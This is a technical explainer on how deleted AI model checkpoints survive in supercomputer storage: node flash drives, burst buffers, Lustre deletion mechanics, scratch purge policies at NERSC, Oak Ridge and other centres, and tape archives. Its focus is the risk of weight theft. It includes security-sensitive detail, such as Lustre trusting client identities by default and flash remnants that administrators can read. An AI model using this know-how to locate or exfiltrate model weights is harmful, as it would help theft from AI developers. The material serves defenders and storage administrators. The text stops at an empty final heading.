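# How snapshots, scratch purges and tape archives in supercomputer storage keep old model checkpoints

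## Checkpoints, file deletion and the storage layers of a supercomputer

A supercomputer for AI training stores files in several layers. The compute nodes have their own drives, all nodes share a large file system, and many sites also keep slower disk, object storage or tape behind it. During training, the software regularly saves the model's state as a checkpoint so that the run can resume after a failure. A long run can write thousands of checkpoints, and users and automatic rules delete the older ones to make room. Deleting a checkpoint from one layer doesn't remove copies in other layers, and sometimes a copy also remains in the same layer, out of the user's sight.

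Leftover checkpoints matter mainly because they contain the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and a checkpoint from the last days of a training run is likely to be nearly as good as the final version.

### What a checkpoint contains

Weights alone are enough to run a model but not to go on training it exactly where it stopped. A checkpoint therefore also holds the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights at each step), the position in the training data and some bookkeeping. The usual size estimate assumes mixed-precision training with an optimizer named Adam. The GPUs compute with weights of 2 bytes each. Alongside these the software keeps a more exact master copy at 4 bytes per weight, and Adam adds two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, at 4 bytes each:

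2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters thus has 2 TB of working weights, and a full checkpoint of it takes up about 14 TB.

Published checkpoint sizes fit this well. In *IO for Large Language Models and secured AI workflows*, Degremont and Dauchy (2024) measured 4.3 TiB for a 340-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA cluster, or 13.9 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, uses checkpoint sizes of 105 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model and 15 TB for a trillion-parameter one, with optimizer state making up 13.2 TB of the larger checkpoint.

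A thief who only wants to run the model can ignore six sevenths of the checkpoint. But the master copy is also a full set of weights, at higher precision, so a team that deletes the 2-byte weights and forgets the optimizer files may leave a complete copy of the model behind. Some files are easy to miss. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes how common training software writes each GPU's share separately, producing hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint. The paper also lists reasons to keep old checkpoints besides crash recovery, including studying how a model develops and returning to an earlier state when training becomes unstable.

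### How often production runs save one

The best public figures come from storage telemetry. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) surveys more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs on 18 clusters at AI cloud providers. Every run used more than 1,024 GPUs, and the models ranged from 45 billion to over a trillion parameters. Lockwood works for VAST Data, whose storage systems supplied the telemetry. These systems record when data arrive and how much, but not what a job does on its own nodes, so he grouped the bursts of writing into runs statistically. He then estimated each run's checkpoint size and calculated the model's size from it at 14 bytes per parameter, with an uncertainty of about 15 percent.

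The average was about 2,100 checkpoints per run. In one run of an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes to arrive. At 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint was about 11 TB, so the run produced roughly 400 TB a day. Keeping a month of these checkpoints would take about 12 PB.

In a 2026 talk, *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, Lockwood analyzed a larger sample of 931 training jobs on 22 clusters and found a shorter median checkpoint interval of 10 minutes. Model size accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the interval and the number of GPUs for 2 percent, while 63 percent was unexplained. Lockwood concluded that users seem to pick the interval arbitrarily. Knowing a model's size therefore gives an outsider little idea of how many checkpoints its training left behind.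 Neither analysis reports how long the customers kept their checkpoints.

ByteDance's figures are of the same order of magnitude. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces five representative training tasks on roughly 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs. Checkpoints were 1 to 10 TB, and the tasks saved one every 200 or 500 steps, which works out to every half hour to two hours at their step times.

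MLCommons calculates shorter intervals from the 419 failures Meta had in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators. Allowing for 20 checkpoints between failures, it gets one checkpoint every 9.3 minutes at Meta's scale and one every 1.5 minutes on 100,000 accelerators. Lockwood attributes the slower pace on shared storage to jobs saving more often to drives inside the compute nodes and copying only some of those checkpoints to the shared system. If so, his counts omit many short-lived copies.

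### What deletion does on a parallel file system

Most Unix users delete files with `rm`, which calls unlink to remove a name from a directory. The file system frees the data only when nothing else refers to the file.

On a parallel file system this work falls to several machines. Lustre, the open-source system on most of the largest supercomputers, has metadata servers for names, permissions and file layouts, and separate storage servers for contents. The Lustre Wiki's *Understanding Lustre Internals* explains the connection between them. Lustre cuts a file into chunks, 1 MB by default, and can deal them out in turn to several storage targets, each of which collects its share in one data object. The file's record on the metadata server lists those objects. A deletion then runs as follows:

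1. The user's node asks the metadata server to unlink the name.
2. The metadata server removes the name and, if that was the last reference, drops the file's record. The command returns, and the file is gone from the directory.
3. In the background, the storage servers destroy the data objects and mark their blocks as free.

The last step can be noticeably delayed. In *question regarding du vs df on lustre*, Jensen (2022) described deleting benchmark files from an experimental flash-based system. The directory tree then held 38 MB, but the file system still reported 3.9 TB in use, and the two figures took several hours to agree. Dilger (2022), a lead developer of Lustre, replied that unlink returns immediately but the objects are deleted later, and suggested that a few huge objects might be waiting to be deleted behind many small ones. He did not think this should take hours on flash.

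A freed block normally keeps its old contents until the file system gives it to another file and new data overwrite them. On a busy system that may happen soon, but nothing guarantees it. With flash drives, the file system can send a TRIM command to report which blocks it no longer needs, and the drive may then clear them, though not necessarily at once. *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond* (Dilger, 2026) lists better TRIM handling among the server improvements for current and coming releases.

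Reading these remains requires administrator access to a storage server, or the drive itself. For a large striped file, the reader would also have to reassemble chunks from many targets without the record that mapped them. This is a real obstacle, but storage vendors and standards bodies don't rely on it. *Secure deletion*, part of IBM's manual for its parallel file system Storage Scale, acknowledges that someone might retrieve the data blocks of deleted files, and instructs administrators to destroy the encryption key as well. The US standards institute NIST defines sanitization as removing data thoroughly enough to give reasonable assurance against recovery. Its current guidance, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), covers cryptographic erase.

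All this assumes that the deletion runs to the end. Several things can stop it earlier:

- A program still has the file open. The Linux kernel's documentation on the *Orphan file* describes files that have lost their last name but stay alive because some process is using them. Lustre does the same, so an evaluation job that hangs with a checkpoint open can keep the data in place.
- The file has a second hard link, that is, another name in the same file system. Removing one name leaves the contents readable under the other.
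- A snapshot from before the deletion still refers to the old blocks.
- The file system has a trash can and moves the file there. Lustre's developers plan one for version 2.18, and according to the Lustre Wiki's *Trash Can/Undelete HLD*, a design document, only a second deletion or automatic cleaning destroys the data objects.
- Archiving software has already copied the file to tape or object storage, where the copy can outlive the name on disk.
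- An administrator has set a storage target inactive on the metadata server, perhaps for maintenance. Dilger (2017), in *lfs_migrate*, warned that the metadata server then cannot delete objects on that target.

Ordinary users can close their own programs and remove their own hard links without help. Most of the other mechanisms that keep a deleted file's data depend on settings that administrators chose. In every case, `rm` succeeds without printing a message.

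### The layers

The copies nearest the GPUs are in the compute nodes' main memory and flash drives. An NVIDIA DGX H100 node has about 30 TB of local flash, enough in theory for two complete checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, though each node usually holds only part of one. AI developers save there because the speed grows with the number of nodes and other users' jobs don't slow it down. Whether the files remain after the job ends depends on how the site cleans up its nodes.

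Some public computing centres have put a burst buffer, a pool of fast flash storage, between the nodes and the main file system. A job can write its checkpoint to the buffer quickly and carry on while software copies the data to slower disks. The checkpoint then exists in both places until the buffer is cleared.

When most users speak of the machine's storage, they mean the parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers and shows them to all nodes as one directory tree. Dilger's 2026 talk lists xAI, NVIDIA and two US national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore, as sites that use Lustre, one such file system. IBM Storage Scale is another, with a different internal design. Centres commonly run part of this layer as scratch, meaning temporary space without backup, and purge files there that have gone unused for a set time.

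Project storage holds files a team wants to keep for months or years. It is slower than scratch and has quotas, but it is more likely to have snapshots or a backup. A checkpoint copied there temporarily can easily outlast the original on scratch.

Tape and object storage form the archive. Hierarchical storage management copies files there and can then free the disk space while keeping each file's name in the directory. Dilger's diagram of a full Lustre installation shows tape in the archive alongside the cloud stores of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. NERSC in California and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, are public centres with large tape archives.

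Checkpoints are also copied to other sites. While training its models, ByteDance tests them on separate clusters, often in another data centre, and each test converts the latest checkpoint into a form ready for use. Fetching the files over the long-distance network was slow, so Chen and colleagues had the storage system replicate checkpoints in advance. Together with related changes, this cut the waste per test from 16,800 GPU hours to 4,000. Savings that large give developers a strong reason to make more copies, and a thief would want the converted ones because they are ready to use.

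### Training without a parallel file system

Not every large cluster has a parallel file system, and Lockwood, in *LLM training without a parallel file system*, argued in February 2025 that training does not need one. He was then working on one of the largest supercomputers in the world, which had none. His argument starts from the way training uses many GPUs. They hold identical replicas of the model, and a checkpoint has to save only one, so its size does not grow with the cluster. For a checkpoint of 500 GB he described this routine:

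| Destination | Time to copy | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The node's main memory | About 1 second | Every step |
| A neighbouring node's flash drive | About 10 seconds | Every tenth of these |
| Shared storage | 1 to 2 minutes | Every 10 minutes |

The shared storage then needs only about 1 GB/s of bandwidth. It receives a finished file in one sequential stream, which suits an object store. The directory tree and strict consistency of a parallel file system add overhead without helping.

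Practice partly supports Lockwood's view. ByteDance trains models of up to a trillion parameters on HDFS, a file system from the era of big-data processing, which it chose because it was already in place and could hold exabytes cheaply. DeepSeek, according to Lockwood, sends its checkpoints to its own system, 3FS. xAI and NVIDIA, however, use Lustre, and Lockwood grants that parallel file systems work but objects to their expense. The details of Lustre and Storage Scale therefore do not apply to every AI developer, but the surplus of copies does, because Lockwood's routine itself puts the same model in memory, on a neighbour's drive and in shared storage.

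### Why extra copies matter for theft

A thief can steal a model through an old checkpoint even if the developer guards the current one well. Each copy has its own permissions and administrators, and the thief needs only the least protected copy. That could plausibly be an old one, since nobody is using it and its owner may believe it no longer exists.

Degremont and Dauchy describe how weak the protection inside a cluster can be. By default, Lustre accepts any client that mounts it and whatever user identity that client presents. Somebody who controls one such machine can therefore pose as another user and read that user's files. A single node in their tests moved 91 GiB per second, fast enough to transfer the 2 TB of working weights of a trillion-parameter model in about 20 seconds. Getting the data out of the building is a separate and probably harder problem.

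The remedy they describe is Kerberos, a system in which users and machines prove their identity with cryptographic tickets. Authentication alone had no measurable effect on large transfers. Adding checksums or encryption to the traffic cut bandwidth by up to 85 percent with many clients, and they advised against using either for the storage servers. Strong authentication also doesn't control access to copies on tape or in another data centre, which have their own access rules.

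Each copy of a checkpoint that a developer removes leaves one fewer to guard. But a run that fails several times a day needs recent checkpoints in more than one place, and researchers have good uses for some of the older ones. The case for removing copies is strongest for those that nobody chose to keep.

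## Copies on compute-node drives and burst buffers

Large training jobs save checkpoints close to the GPUs first, because shared storage can't store them often enough. Mazzie (2026), in *Take a Break*, estimated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 50 to 60 failures a day. To stay productive 97.5 percent of the time, it would have to save a checkpoint every 30 to 40 seconds, more than twice as often as MLCommons calculates for a cluster of that size. A local drive can store a checkpoint in 1 to 2 seconds, but the job can't reach that copy if the machine goes down, so the software makes further copies elsewhere.

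### Multi-tier checkpointing

Google sells a system of this kind to its cloud customers. Messer and Kakurin (2025), in *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing*, explain how it works:

1. Each node saves its share of the checkpoint to its own main memory. Other systems use a local flash drive.
2. A background program copies that share to one or more partner nodes. It prefers a "near" partner with a fast connection, plus a "far" one in another group of machines that is unlikely to fail at the same time.
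3. The program sends some of the checkpoints on to shared storage, in this case Google's Cloud Storage.
4. Once every node has saved a newer checkpoint, the program deletes the older ones, except those it is still sending to Cloud Storage.

With both a near and a far partner, the number of copies of one checkpoint changes as follows:

| Moment | Copies on the nodes | Copies in shared storage |
|---|---|---|
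| Just after saving | 1 | 0 |
| After copying to the partners | 3 | 0 |
| During the transfer to shared storage | 3 | 1, incomplete |
| After the transfer | 3 | 1 |
| After clean-up on the nodes | 0 | 1, or none if the program skipped this checkpoint |

If each of a job's identical model replicas saves its own checkpoint, there is one copy per replica from the start. Google's program then pairs nodes that already hold the same data and skips the copying between them.

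A training job can access only the volume on its own node. Somebody who lists the checkpoints there won't see the partner copies or the backup, and has to rely on the program to delete them. The copies on the nodes also have to outlast the training process, because a restarted job reads them. Messer and Kakurin don't say how long the backups in Cloud Storage are kept.

Scientific computing has used the same idea for years. The Scalable Checkpoint/Restart (SCR) library caches checkpoints on the nodes, protects them with a redundancy scheme and copies a subset to the parallel file system. Its commands can also copy cached checkpoints there after a failure, so a crash may leave a copy on shared storage that the job would not otherwise have made. *SCR (Scalable Checkpoint Restart)*, a user page from the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, lists settings for how many checkpoints to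 cache and for keeping a second copy on a partner node. Without a partner, the files go by default to `/tmp`, a temporary directory that a site may or may not clear between jobs.

### Drives inside the node: Frontier

Frontier, the exascale machine at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee, has two 1.92 TB flash drives in every compute node. The system combines them into one file system of 3.5 TB per node, or about 32 PB across the machine (Zimmer, 2023, *Frontier NVMe*). A 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would need the drives of at least four nodes, and in practice a job would spread it over many more.

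A job must request the drives when it starts, and they then appear in a directory named after the user. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* makes users responsible for moving their data off afterwards. The site appears to treat the contents as disposable once the job ends. OLCF (2019) described the equivalent drives on Summit, Frontier's predecessor, as ephemeral storage, and the table of retention periods in OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers* has no row for node drives. The user guide's section on the drives doesn't specify whether the site wipes them by deleting the files or by reformatting, or whether it also sends a TRIM command. On El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory (LLNL) in California, each node has a similar area of about 200 GB of private flash space, and the system removes everything in it at the end of the allocation.

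On clusters that use the Slurm scheduler, as Frontier does, administrators usually put such a wipe in an epilog, a script that Slurm runs on each node when a job ends, whether or not the job succeeded. If the training program crashes but the node keeps running, the epilog can still wipe the drive, and any checkpoint not copied elsewhere is lost. If the node itself crashes, the script can't run. Flash keeps its contents without power, so the checkpoint stays on the drive at least until the node comes back. Careful administrators therefore also clear the drives at boot or before the next job.

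Copying in the background can extend a checkpoint's life beyond the job. OLCF's Spectral software runs on reserved processor cores and moves finished files from the node drives to the parallel file system. Users can see in its log when the copying is complete, which may be after the application has ended. On Summit, the scheduler could also keep the transfer going after the job was over, and *Summit Burst Buffer* (Zimmer, 2018) describes how other machines could read the drive's blocks over the network to do this. A wipe has to wait until the transfer finishes, or it may destroy the only copy. OLCF (2021) expected Frontier to require more frequent checkpoints than Summit because it has more components, which increases the need for fast local saves.

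These drives can hold finished weights as well as checkpoints. An example job in OLCF's *Sbcast Conda Environments* uses one command to copy a packed software environment to the drives of all eight nodes. The same command would work for a file of finished weights, for example to run an evaluation. Each node would then have the complete model, which is more useful to a thief than one node's share of a checkpoint.

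A wipe can also miss files because they are on the wrong drive. Crusoe's *How to Fix Missing Local NVMe Mounts and Root Partition Full Errors*, a support page from an AI cloud provider, describes nodes that start without attaching their local flash drives. The directory for local scratch files still exists, but as an ordinary folder on the boot disk, and jobs fill it up. Crusoe calls these leftover files "ghost data". If an administrator reattaches the flash drives without moving the files, Linux hides them beneath the newly attached file system, and clearing the flash doesn't delete them.

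### Allocations that outlive a job: Cori

NERSC's Cori, now retired, kept its fast flash outside the compute nodes. NERSC's *Burst Buffer* describes a 1.8 PB pool on the machine's internal network. Cray's DataWarp software divided the pool into allocations for users. According to NERSC, one reason for this design was that data could stay available between jobs without tying up compute nodes.

If a user requested space for a single job, Slurm cleaned up that space through Cray's software when the job ended. The *Slurm Burst Buffer Guide*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, states that Slurm first copies out the files the user listed, even if the job failed, and then destroys the allocation. According to Cray (2016), this copying happened after the compute nodes became free, so a checkpoint could remain in the buffer while another user's job was already running on the nodes that wrote it.

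If the copying fails, Slurm by default puts the job on hold and keeps the buffer, including the checkpoint, until someone inspects it and destroys it by hand. Administrators can set Slurm to destroy the buffer instead. Slurm also copies the data when a user cancels a running job, unless the user adds the option `--hurry`. If Slurm's central program stops during the clean-up, it resumes the interrupted step when it restarts. These defaults protect researchers' results, but they also keep weights that the owner may no longer want.

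Persistent reservations lasted longer, remaining until somebody destroyed them. A user created one under a name, and any number of jobs could use it. NERSC asked users to remove theirs after six weeks and allowed administrators to do so after eight, but didn't promise that they would. In SchedMD's sample list of DataWarp sessions, every entry has "never" in the expiration column. By default, Slurm lets only operators and administrators create or destroy persistent buffers, so users can destroy their own only if the site allows it.

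The crash of a compute node did not affect a persistent reservation, since the data were on other machines. Trouble in the buffer itself was less predictable:

- After several power losses in late 2021, NERSC advised users whose jobs hung on a reservation to create a new one. Unless they also destroyed the old one, its contents may have stayed behind.
- A job that wrote more than it had requested could leave a buffer node in a state that staff had to repair manually.
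- Too many writes triggered a protection mechanism that made the allocation read-only, sometimes for hours. A user can't delete individual files from a read-only file system.

Ordinary Unix permissions controlled which users could read files on Cori. According to NERSC's policy, administrators can bypass these permissions, and the vendor's support staff may be able to as well.

Newer systems still offer buffers that outlast a single job. *Using Flash-based I/O-Accelerators on Viper-GPU*, from the Max Planck Society's computing centre (MPCDF), describes buffers that one job creates, others use and another destroys. A burst buffer can also work as an automatic cache in front of the parallel file system. *Burst Buffer*, from the South Korean supercomputing centre KISTI, describes a 0.9 PB cache that frees space only when it reaches set levels of fullness, so how long a checkpoint stays there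 depends on how heavily others use the cache. Users need a special command to delete cached data.

### Flash shared by neighbouring nodes: El Capitan

El Capitan's flash storage is near the compute nodes but not inside them. A storage unit called a Rabbit has 16 drives, its own processor, direct connections to 16 compute nodes and a link to the wider network. Users request space with directives in the job script, many of them adopted from DataWarp (LLNL, 2023).

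The usual request creates a file system that lasts as long as the job. Each node can have a private one, or all of the job's nodes can share a small Lustre file system. Near Node Flash's *Rabbit User Interactions* warns that the system discards any data the user has not moved off by the end of the job, either from within the program or with a `copy_out` directive.

Flux's *Rabbit Near-Node Storage* describes the clean-up. Flux, the scheduler, controls when each step begins, and HPE's Data Workflow Services carry it out. After the job's processes end, the nodes detach the file systems, and the Rabbit software copies out any data the user requested and then destroys the file systems. Flux normally counts the job as finished only after this clean-up.

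Flux handles storage errors in nearly the opposite way from Slurm's defaults. If the storage software reports an error, Flux cancels the normal sequence and destroys the file systems without copying anything out. It does the same if a temporary fault lasts longer than a set time, 10 seconds by default. Administrators can also limit how long the detaching and copying may take. On El Capitan, a storage fault is therefore more likely to destroy the only copy of a checkpoint than to leave a forgotten copy behind.

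The exception is a clean-up that gets stuck. A site can set a final time limit, after which Flux lets the job end even though the file systems may still exist. Flux then takes compute nodes with active mounts out of service and disables any Rabbit with active allocations. New jobs can't use that flash, but a checkpoint may remain on it until the Rabbit software or an administrator finishes the clean-up. A compute node's files on the Rabbit also survive if the node crashes, because the drives are in a separate machine.

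Rabbits also offer persistent allocations, which last until a job issues a `destroy_persistent` directive with the allocation's name. That directive fails while another job is using the allocation. The options for creating an allocation include a type, a size and a name, but no expiry date. If the type is Lustre, any compute node in the system can mount the allocation later.

### What remains on a flash drive

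Wiping a node drive or destroying an allocation removes files from view but doesn't necessarily erase the flash. A drive writes flash in pages of several kilobytes, and it can't overwrite a page without first erasing the whole block that contains it, usually several megabytes or more. To avoid erasing a block for every small change, the drive writes new data to an empty page and updates an internal table that maps the computer's addresses to physical locations. The old page drops out of the table, but its contents stay until the drive erases the block.

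Deleting a file does even less, because the drive treats the file's blocks as in use until the computer sends a TRIM command. Many Linux systems send these commands only once a week, although reformatting a drive with the standard XFS tool normally triggers one for the whole drive. Even after a TRIM command, the drive may not erase the blocks immediately.

Overwriting the checkpoint before deleting it, a common precaution with magnetic disks, is unreliable on flash drives because the drive writes the new data to different pages. These drives also contain more flash than their stated capacity, and old pages can remain in this reserve even after the user has filled the visible space.

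Who can recover what depends on how far the process has gone:

- **A later user** can read only files that the clean-up missed and whose permissions allow it. When a program reads part of a new file that it hasn't written yet, the file system returns zeros, not a previous user's data. Rabbits also offer raw allocations, which have no file system to provide this protection. There it depends on the Rabbit software or the drives to clear the space or return zeros.
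- **An administrator** can bypass the file system and read the drive's addresses directly. Before TRIM, this may turn up large parts of a deleted checkpoint. After TRIM, most drives return zeros.
- **Someone holding the drive** might recover pages that the drive has not yet erased, by reading the chips with laboratory equipment. They would have to reconstruct the drive's internal table, and many data-centre drives encrypt their contents as well.

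Frontier stripes each node's data across two drives, so a single stolen drive would yield only fragments of that node's share of the checkpoint. A thief would need drives from many nodes to recover the complete model, unless the job had put a full copy of the weights on each node.

During a training run, new checkpoints replace old data quickly. One workload that Mazzie recorded wrote 39.5 TiB in just under eight hours, enough to fill a 7.68 TB drive more than five times. But nothing later in the run overwrites the last checkpoints, which are usually the ones most worth stealing.

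A drive that no longer responds can't carry out an erase command. NERSC told Cori's users that it could not recover data from a dead drive, but a specialist laboratory may be able to, so physically destroying the drive is safest. Sites can erase working drives with the built-in sanitize command or with cryptographic erase, which destroys the encryption key and leaves the remaining data unreadable.

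Shared flash storage has the same weakness. Dilger's list of TRIM improvements for Lustre servers includes a record of which areas a server has already trimmed, so that it needn't start over after a restart, and a history of TRIM operations for each file system. An administrator could at least use that history to check when the server last trimmed the space left by deleted files.

### Lustre's persistent client cache

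Node drives may also collect checkpoints that no job deliberately saved there. Lustre's persistent client cache, which its developers planned to include in version 2.18, keeps copies of files on the compute node that reads them. The cache is meant for data that jobs read repeatedly, such as training sets and software libraries, but depending on the site's rules it may also keep checkpoints that jobs read to restart training or evaluate a model.

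When a program first opens a suitable file, the node copies it from Lustre to a local directory, such as `/var/cache/lustre`. Later reads come from the local drive. Before using the copy, the node checks its version against the one on the Lustre servers, and a lock means it doesn't have to repeat the check each time. Users or administrators can pin a file to keep it in the cache. If a file is encrypted in Lustre, its cached copy is too.

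The version check prevents programs from reading outdated data through Lustre, but it doesn't by itself clear the local drive. If a user deletes a checkpoint from Lustre, a cached copy could stay in a node's local directory, where an administrator of that node could read it unless it was encrypted. If a thousand nodes had read the file, each could have a copy.

The tool for managing the cache's space and removing old files was still unfinished in April 2026. Dilger listed it and simpler configuration as remaining work for the read-only version of the cache. A version that also accepts writes was only a prototype. Until the removal tool is ready, a site that tries the cache has to delete old copies itself. Wiping the node drives between jobs would delete them only if the wipe covered the cache directory.

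## Scratch purges at Perlmutter and other centres

Checkpoints that a job copies off its compute nodes usually go to scratch, where they stay after the job ends until their owner or the centre's purge deletes them. In the meantime, anyone with read permission can use them.

Centres purge to keep the file system working well, and any removal of sensitive data is a side effect. *HPC Storage Operations* (Chesi, Declerck and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for purging: most file systems work poorly when full, and users don't reliably clean up after themselves. A centre with plenty of free space has little reason to delete anything.

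### Perlmutter's purge

Perlmutter is NERSC's main supercomputer, and its scratch space is a 44 PB Lustre file system built entirely from flash drives. According to NERSC's *Perlmutter Scratch*, the centre may delete any file that nobody has accessed for eight weeks, but the purge starts only when the file system reaches a set level of fullness and stops once usage falls below it. NERSC may also set a longer cutoff, so that older files go before newer ones.

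*Nine Months in the Life of an All-flash File System* (Gerhardt, Simms and colleagues, 2024) explains how NERSC sets the cutoff. Its software keeps an index of file ages and sizes. When usage exceeds the target, the software calculates a "purge horizon", the age beyond which files must be deleted to bring usage back below the target. If the target is 27 PB and users have stored 28 PB, the software in effect adds up file sizes, starting with the oldest file, until it reaches 1 PB. The age of the last file counted is the horizon.

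The purge horizon was then about 365 days, more than six times the advertised eight weeks. Gerhardt and colleagues expected it to change with usage.

The file system slowed down when its storage targets were more than 75 percent full, so NERSC uses the purge to help keep about a quarter of the space free. In October 2023 the centre also began sending TRIM commands more often, so the drives can erase deleted files sooner.

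A file's age depends on which of its timestamps the purge uses. Lustre records three:

- **Access time (atime)** is when a program last read the file.
- **Modification time (mtime)** is when its contents last changed.
- **Change time (ctime)** is when its contents or its metadata, such as its permissions, last changed.

NERSC's user documentation mentions only a file's access time. According to Gerhardt and colleagues, the purge software uses the most recent of the access, modification and change times, so changing a checkpoint's permissions would also postpone its deletion.

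The purge works in four steps:

1. Each week, the software gives every user a list of files that it will probably delete soon. The list is in the user's scratch directory, under `.purge/candidate_<date>.json`.
2. Before deleting a file, the software checks again that it still meets the criteria.
3. It deletes the files that pass this check.
4. It records their names and some metadata, including each file's age at deletion, in `.purge/purged_<date>.json`.

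The first list may be incomplete, and NERSC advises users to back up important files whether or not they appear on it. The purge never deletes anything in the `.purge` directory, so the names of purged checkpoints outlast the weights. Since file names often include the model's name and the training step, anyone with access to the directory could learn which checkpoints existed and when they were purged. The owner can use the same record to confirm that an old checkpoint is no longer on scratch. The record doesn't cover files that users deleted themselves. NERSC may also remove a user's whole scratch directory once the user is no longer active.

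### Eight weeks as a minimum

Suppose a team last reads a checkpoint on 5 January 2026. Eight weeks later is 2 March, but the actual date of deletion depends on what happens in the meantime:

| Circumstances | When the purge may delete the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| The file system is too full, and the cutoff is eight weeks | From 2 March 2026 |
| The same, but a colleague reads the checkpoint on 27 February | From 24 April 2026 |
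| The file system is too full, and the cutoff is 365 days | From 5 January 2027 |
| The file system never reaches the threshold | Not at all |

A researcher who needs the file should plan for eight weeks. Someone who wants to be sure the weights are gone can't rely on any date in the table and has to delete the file by hand.

Quotas may force users with large models to do that anyway. In 2024 each Perlmutter user had 20 TB by default, enough for only one full 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. The same quota would hold about 190 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model at 105 GB each, so a user with smaller models can leave many checkpoints behind without noticing.

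NERSC used to give users a more definite deletion date. Declerck's *Using Robinhood to Purge Data from Lustre File Systems* described the purge in 2014 on Edison, an earlier NERSC machine. Every day it deleted files that nobody had accessed for 12 weeks, however much space was free. NERSC preferred this to waiting until the file system was about 80 percent full, because users had found it frustrating not to know how long their files would last. It also decided against purging the heaviest users' files first, which it considered less fair. Perlmutter's threshold brings back the uncertainty. A fixed age is better for getting rid of old weights because it also sets a latest date for deletion, at least for files that nobody renews or exempts.

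### Old files that a purge misses

Scanning a large file system can take days, according to Chesi and colleagues, and a user may return to a file after the scan has marked it as old. Careful centres therefore check each file again just before deleting it. This keeps them from deleting files that are back in use, but it also leaves some old files in place.

Edison's purge took its list of files to delete from Robinhood, a policy engine that keeps file records in a database. The deletion program compared each record with the file itself and skipped the file if they differed. In four of the six runs Declerck reported, it skipped between about 1,600 and 3,900 files. In the other two, both on 30 March 2014, it skipped about 125,000 files each while deleting 8.6 million and 4.9 million. Robinhood had usually made the list only a short time before, so Declerck suspected the database was out of date,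 not that users had returned to so many files.

Oak Ridge had a similar problem on Orion, the roughly 600 PB Lustre file system that serves Frontier. *Data Management Practices on Large Multi-Tier Lustre Filesystems* (Frenza, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a purge that deletes a file only if its access, modification and change times are all more than 90 days old. To reduce the load on the file system, the first scan uses a quick query called a "lazy stat", which may return outdated times. The deletion program then makes a full query and keeps the file if the two results differ.

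Such mismatches turned out to be fairly common, though the Oak Ridge staff had expected them to be rare. One of the biggest causes was restriping, in which staff move a file's data to different drives and so update its change time. Some files that nobody had restriped also had mismatched times. Later purge runs remove part of this backlog, and staff use a second copy of the purge software to go over individual projects several times. They plan to switch to full queries from the start and may restore a file's old timestamps after restriping it.

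Other files stay because the centre has exempted them. Some projects on Orion are exempt, and NERSC's purge on Edison could exclude particular users, groups and directories. A checkpoint in an exempt directory can stay there indefinitely unless somebody reviews the exemptions.

A purge can delete a checkpoint that was just restored from an archive. One NERSC user unpacked an archive with a program that preserved the original timestamps, and the next purge deleted the restored files because they looked old. NERSC then added a grace period based on the change time, which unpacking does update.

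### Rules at other centres

Several centres have shortened their purge periods. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Update to Scratch File Purge Policy* (2025) proposed a cut from 90 to 60 days to relieve pressure on the centre's scratch system, and its *New scratch storage policy implemented* (2025) confirmed the change a month later. *Autodeletion of Scratch Filesystem*, from New Zealand's research computing service, NeSI, announced a cut from 120 to 90 days. A table in *Exploiting User Activeness for Data Retention in HPC Systems* (Zhang, Byna and colleagues, 2021) gives 12 weeks for NERSC and 30 days for the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). TACC's period is now 10 days, according to its *Scratch File System Purge Policy*.

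The table below also includes *Data Retention Policy* from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado and *Scratch File Purging* from Purdue University's RCAC in Indiana. The University of Virginia's rule comes from UVA Research Computing's *Reinstatement of file purging of personal /scratch files on Afton and Rivanna*. Berkeley Lab's *Lawrencium Scratch Filesystem* is a draft purge policy for a cluster that previously had none.

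| Centre | Period without use | What counts as use | When deletion happens | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACC | 10 days | Changing a file on any node; reading or running it on a compute node | Any time after the period | None stated |
| NLR | 28 days | Access | To prevent the system from filling up; least recently accessed files first | None stated |
| RCAC (Purdue) | 60 days; 30 on the Bell cluster | Access or a change of contents | In regular runs | None stated |
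| Ohio Supercomputer Center | 60 days | Access | After the period | None stated |
| NeSI | 90 days | Access | Every two weeks, after two weeks' notice | None; users who need longer storage must contact support |
| UVA Research Computing | 90 days | Reading or writing | Daily | None stated; the rule covers personal scratch folders |
| Berkeley Lab (Lawrencium, draft) | 1 year | Access | After the period, with a planned start in mid-2026 | None stated |

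Files can last longer than the stated period even where deletion doesn't depend on how full the storage is. If NeSI's fortnightly scan marks only files that have already reached 90 days, the two weeks' notice means they are deleted after 104 to 118 days. According to the University of Alberta's *scratch purging policy*, four Canadian national clusters delete files on the 15th of each month if their access and change times are both more than 60 days old. A file that just misses one deletion date stays until the next, so the real limit is between two and three months.

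Some centres contact users before deleting anything. According to an older LLNL bulletin, staff asked the heaviest users to remove files as the system approached 80 percent full. If usage still reached 80 percent, staff began a purge, starting with files that nobody had accessed for 60 days. NeSI and the Canadian clusters send e-mails. RCAC no longer does, but its `purgelist` command shows users which of their files are due for removal.

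Such warnings may remind a team to delete a forgotten checkpoint, but they also encourage people to copy files to storage that keeps them longer. NeSI (2025) suggested moving files to a project directory or to its long-term storage service, and NERSC recommends its tape archive for important data.

### Reading, touching and evasion

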